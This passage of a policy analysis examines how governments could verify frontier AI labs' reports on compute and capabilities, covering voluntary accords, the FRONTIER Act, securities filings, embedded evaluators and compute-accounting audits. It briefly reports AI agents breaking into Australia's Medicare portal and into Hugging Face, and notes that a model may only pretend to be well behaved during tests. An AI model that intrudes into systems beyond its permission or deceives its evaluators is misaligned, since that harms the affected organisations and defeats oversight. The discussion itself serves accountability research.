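All of those reports stay inside the company. None of the four commitments, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), involves sending anything to the government. The companies do not have to publish their audit results and face no penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government will not appoint a common auditor and that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no single testing method.

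The accord had no dates until the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards in place and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. The auditors could eventually know a great deal about the labs. The task force may learn some of it at meetings, but only if the companies choose to share it.

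### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, would turn many of these arrangements into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the reports, and its requirements would increase with a company's size. They would start at the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

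Every developer above that line would publish a report on each new model by its release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. This copies California's rule but closes a loophole by requiring the Under Secretary to agree to any other schedule. Large developers would also pay for an annual independent audit.

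The biggest change is that "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not hold back an unwelcome draft. It would have to describe any limits on its access, and certify that its report was accurate and left out nothing material. If it later found that a company's statements were no longer accurate, it would have seven days to report this.

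These verifiers would judge whether a company manages catastrophic risk adequately, including the risk from internal use. They would probably see figures for compute and unreleased models in the process, and the Under Secretary could ask for the supporting material. But the bill does not require anyone to report those figures. Training compute determines whether the bill covers a company, but it is not among the listed contents of the public report or the annual registration statement.

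Penalties are up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The bill bans knowingly inaccurate or misleading statements in the public model reports. The ban does not cover the confidential summaries on internal use, so officials would have to rely on the general law against false statements for those.

Congress has made little progress with the bill. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The original text would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month,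 according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a rival bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

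### What a lab tells its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where anyone, including governments, can read it. The S-1 is still a self-report, but the company has stronger reasons to get it right than in almost any other disclosure. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contained an important falsehood when it took effect, or left out an important fact that it needed to include. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

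Officials can learn a lot this way, as Anthropic's S-1 shows. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) drew on a filing of 2 November that reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion and future spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. No government report on AI requires a figure like the $895 billion, from which officials can learn a good deal about Anthropic's ambitions. But they can't tell from a dollar figure how many chips the money will buy, which is also true of the sums pledged by the Genesis Mission's partners.

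Anthropic addressed its strategic position more directly in an amended S-1 of 10 November, disclosing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI greatly accelerating research progress. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published its own assessment of the acceleration, and it had also judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated it. Investors received a fuller account in November than readers of the August report had, though the timing does not prove that METR's work or the securities laws prompted the disclosure.

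Independent accountants audit the financial figures in an S-1, and SEC staff review the filing and can ask for changes, but neither tests AI models. The law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, who may care far more about revenue than about an unreleased model's skill at designing experiments. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, also files regular reports, but they cover the whole group and do not show how many chips DeepMind uses.

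The table sets these channels side by side.

| Channel | Who reports, and when | What the government gets | Who checks | Penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers above 10^26 operations and holders of large clusters; quarterly under the proposed rule | Training plans, security, test results, cluster size | Commerce Department, mainly through questions | Up to 5 years in prison |
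| EU AI Act | Developers selling in the EU, within 2 weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP | Notification; training compute and other documents on request | AI Office, which can test models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, at release and then at least every 6 months for top models | Report on uses, risks and safeguards | AI Office | The Act's fines, if the developer also breaks the Act |
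| California SB 53 | Large developers, normally every 3 months; incidents within 15 days | Summary of risks from internal use | Nobody routinely | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers above 10^26 operations; incidents within 72 hours | Incident reports | New state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| CAISI agreements | Five labs, by choice | Access to models before and after release | CAISI runs its own tests | General law on false statements |
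| June 2026 order | Any developer, by choice, up to 30 days before release to partners | Access to models with strong cyber skills | National Security Agency and others | General law on false statements |
| White House Accord | Six companies, to their own boards | Nothing automatically | Auditors the companies hire | None |
| Securities filings | Companies selling shares to the public | Finances, commitments and risks that matter to investors | Accountants and SEC staff | Lawsuits; prison for wilful falsehood |
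| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations; risk summaries every 3 months from large ones | Risk summaries, incidents, verifiers' reports | Licensed verifiers, for the largest | Up to $1 million a day |

California's maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue of about $185 million a day. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, an EU fine of 3% of turnover would be about $2 billion. On money alone, Anthropic has far more reason to be careful with an answer to the EU than with a quarterly summary to California, although a public finding that it had lied would hurt it anywhere.

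### What no channel requires

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

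None of the channels above would have reliably brought the news to Australia sooner. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and any report would have gone to Californian officials. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the report goes to the AI Office. The FRONTIER Act would drop California's injury condition, so it might well have required a report on the breach, but to Washington and within 72 hours. The 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred. Victims cannot always report a breach themselves. PYMNTS notes that some organisations never noticed that AI models had broken into their systems during tests this year.

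Lieu's existing bill on incidents, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a different gap. It covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent used an unreleased model, and the breach began during an internal test.

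No channel requires labs to report the ordinary business information that matters most for judging their strategic position. The first item is a lab's total compute. The EU can ask for the compute used for one model, and a securities filing may give spending commitments in dollars, but no law or agreement obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to tell a government how many chips it is using. Executive Order 14110 would have given the US government some of this information for the largest sites.

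Labs also do not have to report how they divide their compute among training, experiments, internal use and customers. Officials need this breakdown to interpret any total. For example, two labs could each have a million H100-equivalents, but one might use 500,000 of them to research and build its next models while the other uses 200,000.

No reporting channel requires labs to regularly compare their best internal model with their best released one. METR found unreleased models at Anthropic. If those models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, California's rules could require Anthropic to summarise the catastrophic risks of using them, but not to name them, give their scores or state when their training ended. CAISI can test an unreleased model that a lab brings to it, but the lab does not have to disclose that it has since trained a better one.

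## Four views on how far to rely on developers' reports

Almost everyone who wants to close these gaps agrees that labs should tell governments more, but they disagree about what an official can safely conclude from a lab's report. Some would act on a report as long as the law punished false ones. Some would wait until independent people with access to the lab had checked it, and others want officials to gather the evidence themselves. Critics of compute-based policy worry that even accurate figures are a poor guide to which lab is ahead.

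Few organisations hold only one of these views. OpenAI relies on developers' reports but also wants outside audits, and advocates of government inspection still want labs to file reports.

### Acting on reports that the law backs

A lab usually knows what its new model can do before anyone outside has used it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from this advantage and makes the most careful case for building oversight around reports. Three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, and the rest were at universities and policy institutes. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators who lack the labs' information will focus on the wrong things. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, did not deal with general-purpose models at all.

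Developers can also report risks before any harm occurs, as Kolt and colleagues propose. When they wrote, the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only harms from AI systems already in use. Under their proposal, a lab would tell the government about its current and upcoming training runs, including the compute, data and model design. It would also report test results, near misses and any sign that a model could help with hacking or biological weapons. An official who learned that a model had gained a new biological capability could then bring in specialists and ask for more tests.

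Companies have reasons to withhold information, such as protecting trade secrets and their reputations and avoiding lawsuits, and much of the proposal aims to weaken those reasons. Only governments would see how a lab builds its models. Other labs and independent experts would get information about risks and safeguards, but a lab would have to share its own to receive any. An accident report would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's design, training methods and compute. The law could also protect companies from liability arising from taking part. In a voluntary version, each company would pay a deposit and get it back in stages if it took part in good faith.

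Penalties are supposed to keep the reports honest. Kolt and colleagues expect that if the law punished negligent as well as deliberate misreporting, developers would set up internal procedures to get their reports right. Officials would not have to check every figure for this to work. Suppose a lab would gain G dollars by lying, the penalty is F dollars, and the chance that someone exposes the lie is p. On average, the lie costs the lab more than it brings in if:

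p × F > G

With a 10% chance of exposure, California's maximum fine of $1 million deters only lies worth less than $100,000 to the company, while an EU fine of $2 billion would deter lies worth up to $200 million. Prison sentences, lawsuits and reputational damage add to the penalty, and employees who can safely speak out raise the chance of exposure.

OpenAI proposed similar incentives in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal law published on 2 June 2026. The law would build on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would publish reports on how they assess severe risks and decide whether to release a model, and would report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers and impose "enforceable consequences" on companies that broke the rules. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI wants the federal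 law to replace state laws on the same risks.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before the public could use them. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that governments, not companies, should ultimately set the rules, but its plan leaves each release decision to the company and relies on publicity and liability to keep that company careful.

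OpenAI concedes that tests before release may not show officials how capabilities develop over time. It is particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It proposes that developers share measurements of this with CAISI and that outside assessors check them periodically, so officials would not rely on developers' reports alone on this subject.

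Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, take a similar view. Their bill would require only the very largest companies to let in a licensed verifier. They evidently think reports, penalties and some auditing are enough for everyone else.

Supporters of this approach consider misreporting the most serious objection to it. Kolt and colleagues list it among the problems with their own framework, since developers may omit or misstate information, by accident or on purpose. They also warn that a duty to disclose test results could discourage some developers from testing thoroughly. A lab that never runs a test can truthfully report that it found nothing.

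Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, develops this point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan of the same title. She notes that a lab would write its own report and decide what to redact as a trade secret or a security risk. The annual auditor would check whether the lab had followed its own safety framework, but nobody would check whether the report was complete or the redactions were reasonable. A fine for false statements doesn't help if the important fact has been lawfully redacted.

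Some of the quantities that matter most have no agreed definition. Nobody can prove that a lab misstated its progress towards recursive self-improvement if experts have no accepted way to measure it. Khan points to a 2022 law requiring American companies to report critical cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents count. She suggests a fixed list of contents for each report, a confidential, unredacted version for the regulator, and someone with authority to rule on disputed redactions.

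Legal penalties may even make reports less candid. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could easily game a compulsory risk report. He says Anthropic already produces one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another "for real". He thinks the best risk reports are useful because their writers respect the spirit of the exercise, and he doubts a statute could require that.

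### Waiting for independent people inside the lab

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the state's policymakers, adopted the arms-control motto "trust but verify". Many people at Anthropic and METR emphasize verifying. They accept that the labs know most, but want independent people to check inside the labs before anyone relies on the labs' conclusions.

Supporters of giving evaluators deep access argue that publication alone cannot solve the problem, because a lab has good reasons not to publish the evidence outsiders need to check its claims. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers some of its safety information useful to criminals and some, including information about compute and training, commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore prefers to give a few evaluators deep access and let them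 publish reasoned conclusions.

Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks to spot dangerous behaviour early, because a large bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the idea its most prominent statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, and he proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier lab, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The evaluators come first because a promise to slow down is of little use if nobody can tell whether a company is keeping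 it. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI later made a similar commitment.

An outside tester given a finished model for a few weeks can measure what it does. An evaluator working inside the lab can also learn how the company trained it, which other models exist and whether staff follow the rules. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Such access could close the gap that worries Khan, because an evaluator can see what a report leaves out.

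METR's six-person team at Anthropic is the main example so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October the team had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff can talk to the team much as they would to colleagues. The team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share such details when they are important enough.

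According to Infobae, Anthropic believes that evaluators of the most advanced models need four things:

- enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to be well behaved
- financial and operational independence from the company
- access that extends to how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work
- freedom to publish what they find

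Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can demand redactions in a few categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

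METR had asked for slightly different guarantees the day before Anthropic announced the arrangement. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. METR needed some access to the evidence to find the weaknesses in Anthropic's February risk report.

Anthropic has also proposed stricter legal requirements over time. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator for each frontier developer. On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed five principles for legislation. He also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

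Under the plan proposed by the head of Anthropic, developers would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The plan also includes a power to block the training or use of a model if its safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that every frontier company would have to admit evaluators, who would judge whether its risk controls were adequate and confirm that they worked as described.

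The waiting period shows why Amodei thinks inside access is important. If a lab promised to wait 60 days but secretly began using the model internally on day 10, customers wouldn't notice, but an evaluator who could see what the lab's researchers were using might notice within days. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait.

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen suggest similar checks for compute in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Each lab would publish, perhaps every two weeks, how it divides its compute among customers, research and other uses, and a third-party auditor would verify each disclosure.

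Dean and Larsen want penalties too. They would start by making the disclosure part of a lab's safety framework under California law, then move it as soon as possible to somewhere with real liability, such as the company's financial disclosures. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be very sure they weren't lying. But executives might still deceive the public, or staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. A lab could also mislead people without explicitly lying, by mislabeling work that makes its models more capable. Dean and Larsen include the auditor partly because penalties do not deal with these problems well.

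People who favour inside access worry most about the evaluators' independence. Bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Reuters also found that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Mowshowitz praised the commitments but thinks neither lab has fully given evaluators the access that employees have, because both have intellectual property to protect.

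Karpf (2026) goes further in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed new rules. Even if Amodei is sincere, a leading company has an interest in how fast its competitors are allowed to move. Amodei's answer is that governments should require every frontier lab to give evaluators access. This would stop a company from ending evaluators' access when they became inconvenient, but it would not settle who chooses and pays them.

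Strategic position is also difficult to judge from the work of evaluators like METR, because they mainly assess risk and officials get only what they publish. If METR confirmed that a lab's safeguards worked but the lab redacted how much compute it was using, the public would learn more about the danger but nothing about the lab's lead. The ban on seeing a model's architecture has a similar effect, because a better design may be what puts a lab ahead.

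### Getting the evidence without relying on the labs

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to do the checking. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that if nobody independent confirms that a lab meets safety standards, the public has only the lab's promises. Private verifiers could help later, but no healthy market for them exists yet, and ARI doesn't want safety to depend on one emerging. ARI therefore proposes that government examiners inspect every covered developer from the start.

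ARI's plan covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Only a handful would qualify. Federal teams would test their models, including those used only inside the company. A separate team would examine each company's safety practices from the inside, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. ARI wants both because each can expose problems the other would miss. For example, a test might reveal that a company had done nothing about a model that crossed a danger threshold, and an examination might reveal that it had never run the required tests.

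ARI would also eventually let licensed private verifiers help judge whether a lab follows its own safety framework, but it would always leave the government to judge whether the framework is good enough. A lab could follow a weak framework perfectly, and an auditor who checked only compliance would then give it a clean result.

Labs would still have to file reports, particularly on how far they had automated their own research. ARI models these on the filings that public companies make to the SEC. They would be confidential and quarterly, with an extra filing within four business days of any major change. They would mainly contain figures an examiner could check, such as the share of compute that AI systems use for autonomous research and the proportion of the systems' work that a person reviews. A lab's own estimate of how much time AI saved its researchers would only supplement these figures.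 A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for telling the truth or correcting an honest mistake.

ARI wants governments to have this evidence partly because, if only the labs can see progress speeding up, they also decide when everyone else finds out. Researchers disagree about whether automated AI research will lead to runaway progress or stall. The evidence that could settle the disagreement comes from models that labs use internally, and the labs have commercial reasons to keep it private.

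The Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally favours faster innovation, nonetheless supports stronger government capacity. It believes officials need more than "open letters and private studies from AI companies" to judge claims about automated research. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and has previously suggested 184 staff. Some would work inside the labs, where they could learn about major research projects, internal models and attitudes to risk. CAISI would share its expertise directly with a senior official in the White House or the cabinet.

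The staffing looks possible. METR has six people at Anthropic. If CAISI placed six at each of five labs, it would need 30, about a sixth of the staff IFP suggests. Khan also thinks that with only about five frontier labs, the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. But six people per lab might not be enough for everything ARI wants, which includes examining each lab's work on five kinds of risk.

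IFP and ARI disagree about how much the law should make labs disclose. IFP wants labs to publish far more, including how they divide their compute and how their internal models compare with their public ones. But it would keep this disclosure voluntary and limit legal duties to matters such as risk management and incidents. ARI would require quarterly filings on research automation. CAISI staff inside the labs would be especially valuable under IFP's plan, because they could see some of what the companies had chosen not to publish.

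A lab's lead depends on its competitors, some of which are in China, and no American law is likely to produce a reliable report from DeepSeek on its unreleased models. This is the strongest reason for governments to gather their own information. IFP therefore wants US intelligence agencies to learn where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they use it. The agencies could combine satellite images and infrared sensing with intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales. IFP compares this to the way intelligence agencies track nuclear material in support of international inspectors.

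This is also a response to the problem of undeclared training runs. IFP argues that technical checks can support an international agreement only if each side is confident that the other has no large hidden data centres. However, IFP proposes monitoring foreign competitors' compute, and does not suggest that intelligence agencies watch American labs in the same way.

The main obstacle is the government's lack of capacity, which both groups acknowledge. IFP writes that the US lacks the institutions to keep up with developments that might signal fully automated research. ARI thinks the government can maintain deep expertise but probably cannot continuously examine every developer and every risk as the industry grows. It would let licensed private firms take over some of the work in stages. The government would always do some examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills and could check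 the firms' results. To protect the firms' independence, labs would pay them through a fund controlled by the regulator, and in the final stage the government would choose one of the two verifiers for each kind of risk.

Khan says the government has classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons experts. But officials need the right clearances and data-sharing agreements to combine them when evaluating a model, and usable agreements do not yet exist. Relatedly, OpenAI urges Congress to give CAISI new duties gradually. Some critics object to governments holding such sensitive information about companies at all.

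### Doubting even accurate figures

In a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argued that a model's training compute has become a worse guide to what the model can do. This calls into question the assumption in the discussion so far that an accurate figure would be useful. Epoch AI itself produces the best-known outside estimates of the labs' compute, so it is not opposed to measuring compute.

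When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining took up 90 to 99% of the compute used to train a model, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a better model. Labs have since found other ways to improve their models, and some can yield far more improvement per operation than others. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. Epoch AI's best guess is that it was made by training an existing model, GPT-4o, further in reasoning, using less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer before it answered. Epoch AI estimates that using the same extra compute for pretraining would have made almost no difference.

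An official who compared only the totals would have seen a difference of less than 10% between the two models. At the time, labs were also increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at a tenth of pretraining compute and both kept growing at those rates, it would overtake pretraining in about four to seven months. No lab could have sustained that growth for long, but the balance between the two could change faster than a regulator could revise a threshold.

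Epoch AI's second argument is that the usual totals leave out some compute. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one and acquires much of its ability with little compute. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of the ability of BERT, the model it imitated, with 3% of the training compute. Most rules count only the compute used to train the small model. A lab can also have one model write training data for another. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained unusually heavily on such data, and writing the data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute. The EU counts that compute but President Biden's order did not, so two accurate declarations could have given different totals for the same model.

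Reward models, which are separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, add to the difficulty. How well they grade strongly affects what the main model learns, and OpenAI's researchers partly credited their reward models for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Labs may generate millions of answers to build a reward model, but the usual compute totals include none of this work. Even if a government counted all these uses, nobody could turn them into a reliable measure of capability, because researchers do not understand well how they combine.

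Tools can also make a model much more useful without further training. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, does this by connecting a Claude model to files and other software. Two labs with equally good models could therefore have products of very different strength.

Other critics reach similar conclusions for different reasons. ARI uses a compute threshold in its own plan but expects it to become less useful as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, and it wants regulators to switch to a definition that refers to capabilities. IFP notes that people outside the labs still know little about how the scale of reinforcement learning affects progress.

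Decisions about staff and priorities can also change a lab's position. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. The delay gives rivals time to catch up, but officials could not have detected it from even a perfect count of Anthropic's chips.

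Accurate information may not settle how dangerous a lab is either. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule that would require each company to keep the risk it creates of human extinction or a comparable disaster below 1% per month. The group thinks a well-run version would be ideal, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods and let them move faster when they had strong evidence of safety. But it acknowledges that risk assessment is subjective. Two competent assessors could agree on every fact about a lab and still estimate very different risks.

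Epoch AI itself gives the best reply to these critics. Like Erben and colleagues, it thinks compute figures can still help officials choose what to inspect, because the most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing where companies spend the most. It suggests combining the figures with tests of capability, or regulating whole companies instead of individual models. But officials who rely on tests either need access to the models or must accept the labs' scores.

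### Where the views part

The dispute depends on four factual questions: whether anyone can check reported compute, whether anyone can check reported capabilities, whether accurate figures would show who is ahead, and whether governments can protect and use the information. The table shows the answers each view depends on.

| Question | Act on reports backed by law | Wait for independent insiders | Let governments find out | Doubt even accurate figures |
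|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check reported compute? | Often enough to make lying a bad bet | Yes, with access to the lab's records and staff | Yes, even when a foreign rival will not cooperate | Either answer will do |
| Can anyone check reported capabilities? | Often enough to make lying a bad bet, using agreed measures | Yes, with access to unreleased models and the evidence behind the scores | Yes, with the government's own tests | Either, but a yes would favour tests over compute figures |
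| Would accurate figures show who is ahead? | Yes, at least roughly | Yes, after someone has checked them | Yes, if officials also have figures for rivals | No |
| Can governments protect and use the information? | Yes, well enough to understand reports and respond in time | Only in part, since evaluators can keep the raw data and pass on conclusions | Yes, including the most sensitive details | Either, since better handling would not make the figures more informative |

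## Whether reported compute can be checked

If a lab tells a government that it has a million H100-equivalents and uses a fifth of them for safety research, officials can check the first number far better than the second. Chips are expensive and use a lot of power, and several other companies know about them, including the chipmaker and usually a cloud company that rents them out. Only people with access to the lab's systems can see what the chips are computing.

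### Adding up what the chips did

Compute accounting is the most direct way to test a lab's declarations against its hardware. An inspector would:

1. list every chip the lab can use, by type and location
2. calculate how much computation those chips could have done in the period
3. add up every use the lab has declared, including training, experiments, serving customers and idle time
4. examine whatever is left over

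A large remainder means that someone has miscounted or left something out. If the remainder is small and the list of chips is complete, any undeclared work must also be small.

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about the 16-bit speed of an H100. If they run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, they can do:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

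If an inspector accounted for 94% of this compute, the missing 6% would be about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold of 10^25. The lab could have used it to train an undeclared model above that threshold. To rule that out, the inspector would have to account for about 97%.

Larger fleets make this harder, because the error is a percentage of the fleet's compute while the threshold is fixed. At the same utilisation, OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents could do about 1.1 × 10^28 8-bit operations in 90 days. Six percent of that is 6.4 × 10^26, enough for six models at 10^26 FLOP each. An inspector looking for one undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP would need to account for 99.9% of the fleet's compute. Compute accounting could therefore rule out a secret project that uses a large share of a lab's chips, but probably not the training of one extra model.

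### Why an honest lab's books may not balance

The calculation depends heavily on utilisation, which an inspector can't read off a data sheet. How much work a chip does depends on the software and the network around it, and *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the same chips in two configurations can deliver entirely different amounts of computing. If the inspector assumed 40% and the chips averaged 45%, the lab in the example would have done 3.9 × 10^25 more operations than expected, a gap twice the size of the 6% error. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's AI programmes, lists predicting a workload's best achievable utilisation as an open research problem.

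Recomputation causes another honest mismatch. During training, the chips run data forward through the model, then work backward to find how each parameter should change. The backward step uses intermediate results from the forward step, which take up a lot of memory. To save memory, labs often discard these results and compute them again during the backward step.

The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token allows two for the forward step and four for the backward step. If the chips repeat the whole forward step, which is called recomputation, they do eight. A lab that used the rule would declare 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for a run in which its chips performed 4.1 × 10^26. Both figures are correct, since the first counts the operations the training required and the second counts those the chips carried out. An inspector who didn't know this would think that 10^26 operations were missing.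 But if the inspector accepted recomputation as an explanation without testing it, an undeclared run of that size could go unnoticed.

Hardware failures have a similar effect. When a chip fails during a run, the lab usually returns to its last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since. Casper and colleagues warn that ambiguities in how to count compute create loopholes in regulation. A rule that did not specify which operations to count would have such a loophole.

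An inspector can avoid much of this by counting chip-hours instead of operations. A hundred thousand chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, however efficiently the lab uses them. This makes the lab's accounts much easier to reconcile, but the inspector learns less about how much training the lab got out of its chips.

### Dean and Larsen's audit

Dean and Larsen's proposal of November 2026 is the most detailed plan so far for checking how an American lab divides its compute. It uses chip-hours and has four steps: logging, classification, disclosure and audit.

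The lab would first record every job on its chips in a database. For a research job, the entry would list the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. For customers' work, it would list the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the results feed into training. The lab would also keep a transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids retaining data.

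The lab would then convert different chips to a common unit, estimate how much capacity sat idle, and sort its research into work that makes models more capable and work that doesn't. AI systems and people would share the sorting. Any work that improves capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition and that many edge cases remain. In their example of a finished disclosure, 64% of a lab's compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to other research and 4% to monitoring for misuse. Another 7% is idle, and the remaining 2% goes to customers' work that the lab later trains on.

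The published disclosure would include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category. The lab would pick these at random, weighting each project by the compute it used. If a tenth of the compute in that category actually went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only a hundredth did, the chance would fall to 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research.

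In the final step, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is robust enough to police a slowdown, because a company under orders to slow down would have strong reasons to cheat. Two of their biggest concerns are that a company could use compute that isn't in its own records or label capabilities work as something else. They want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither.

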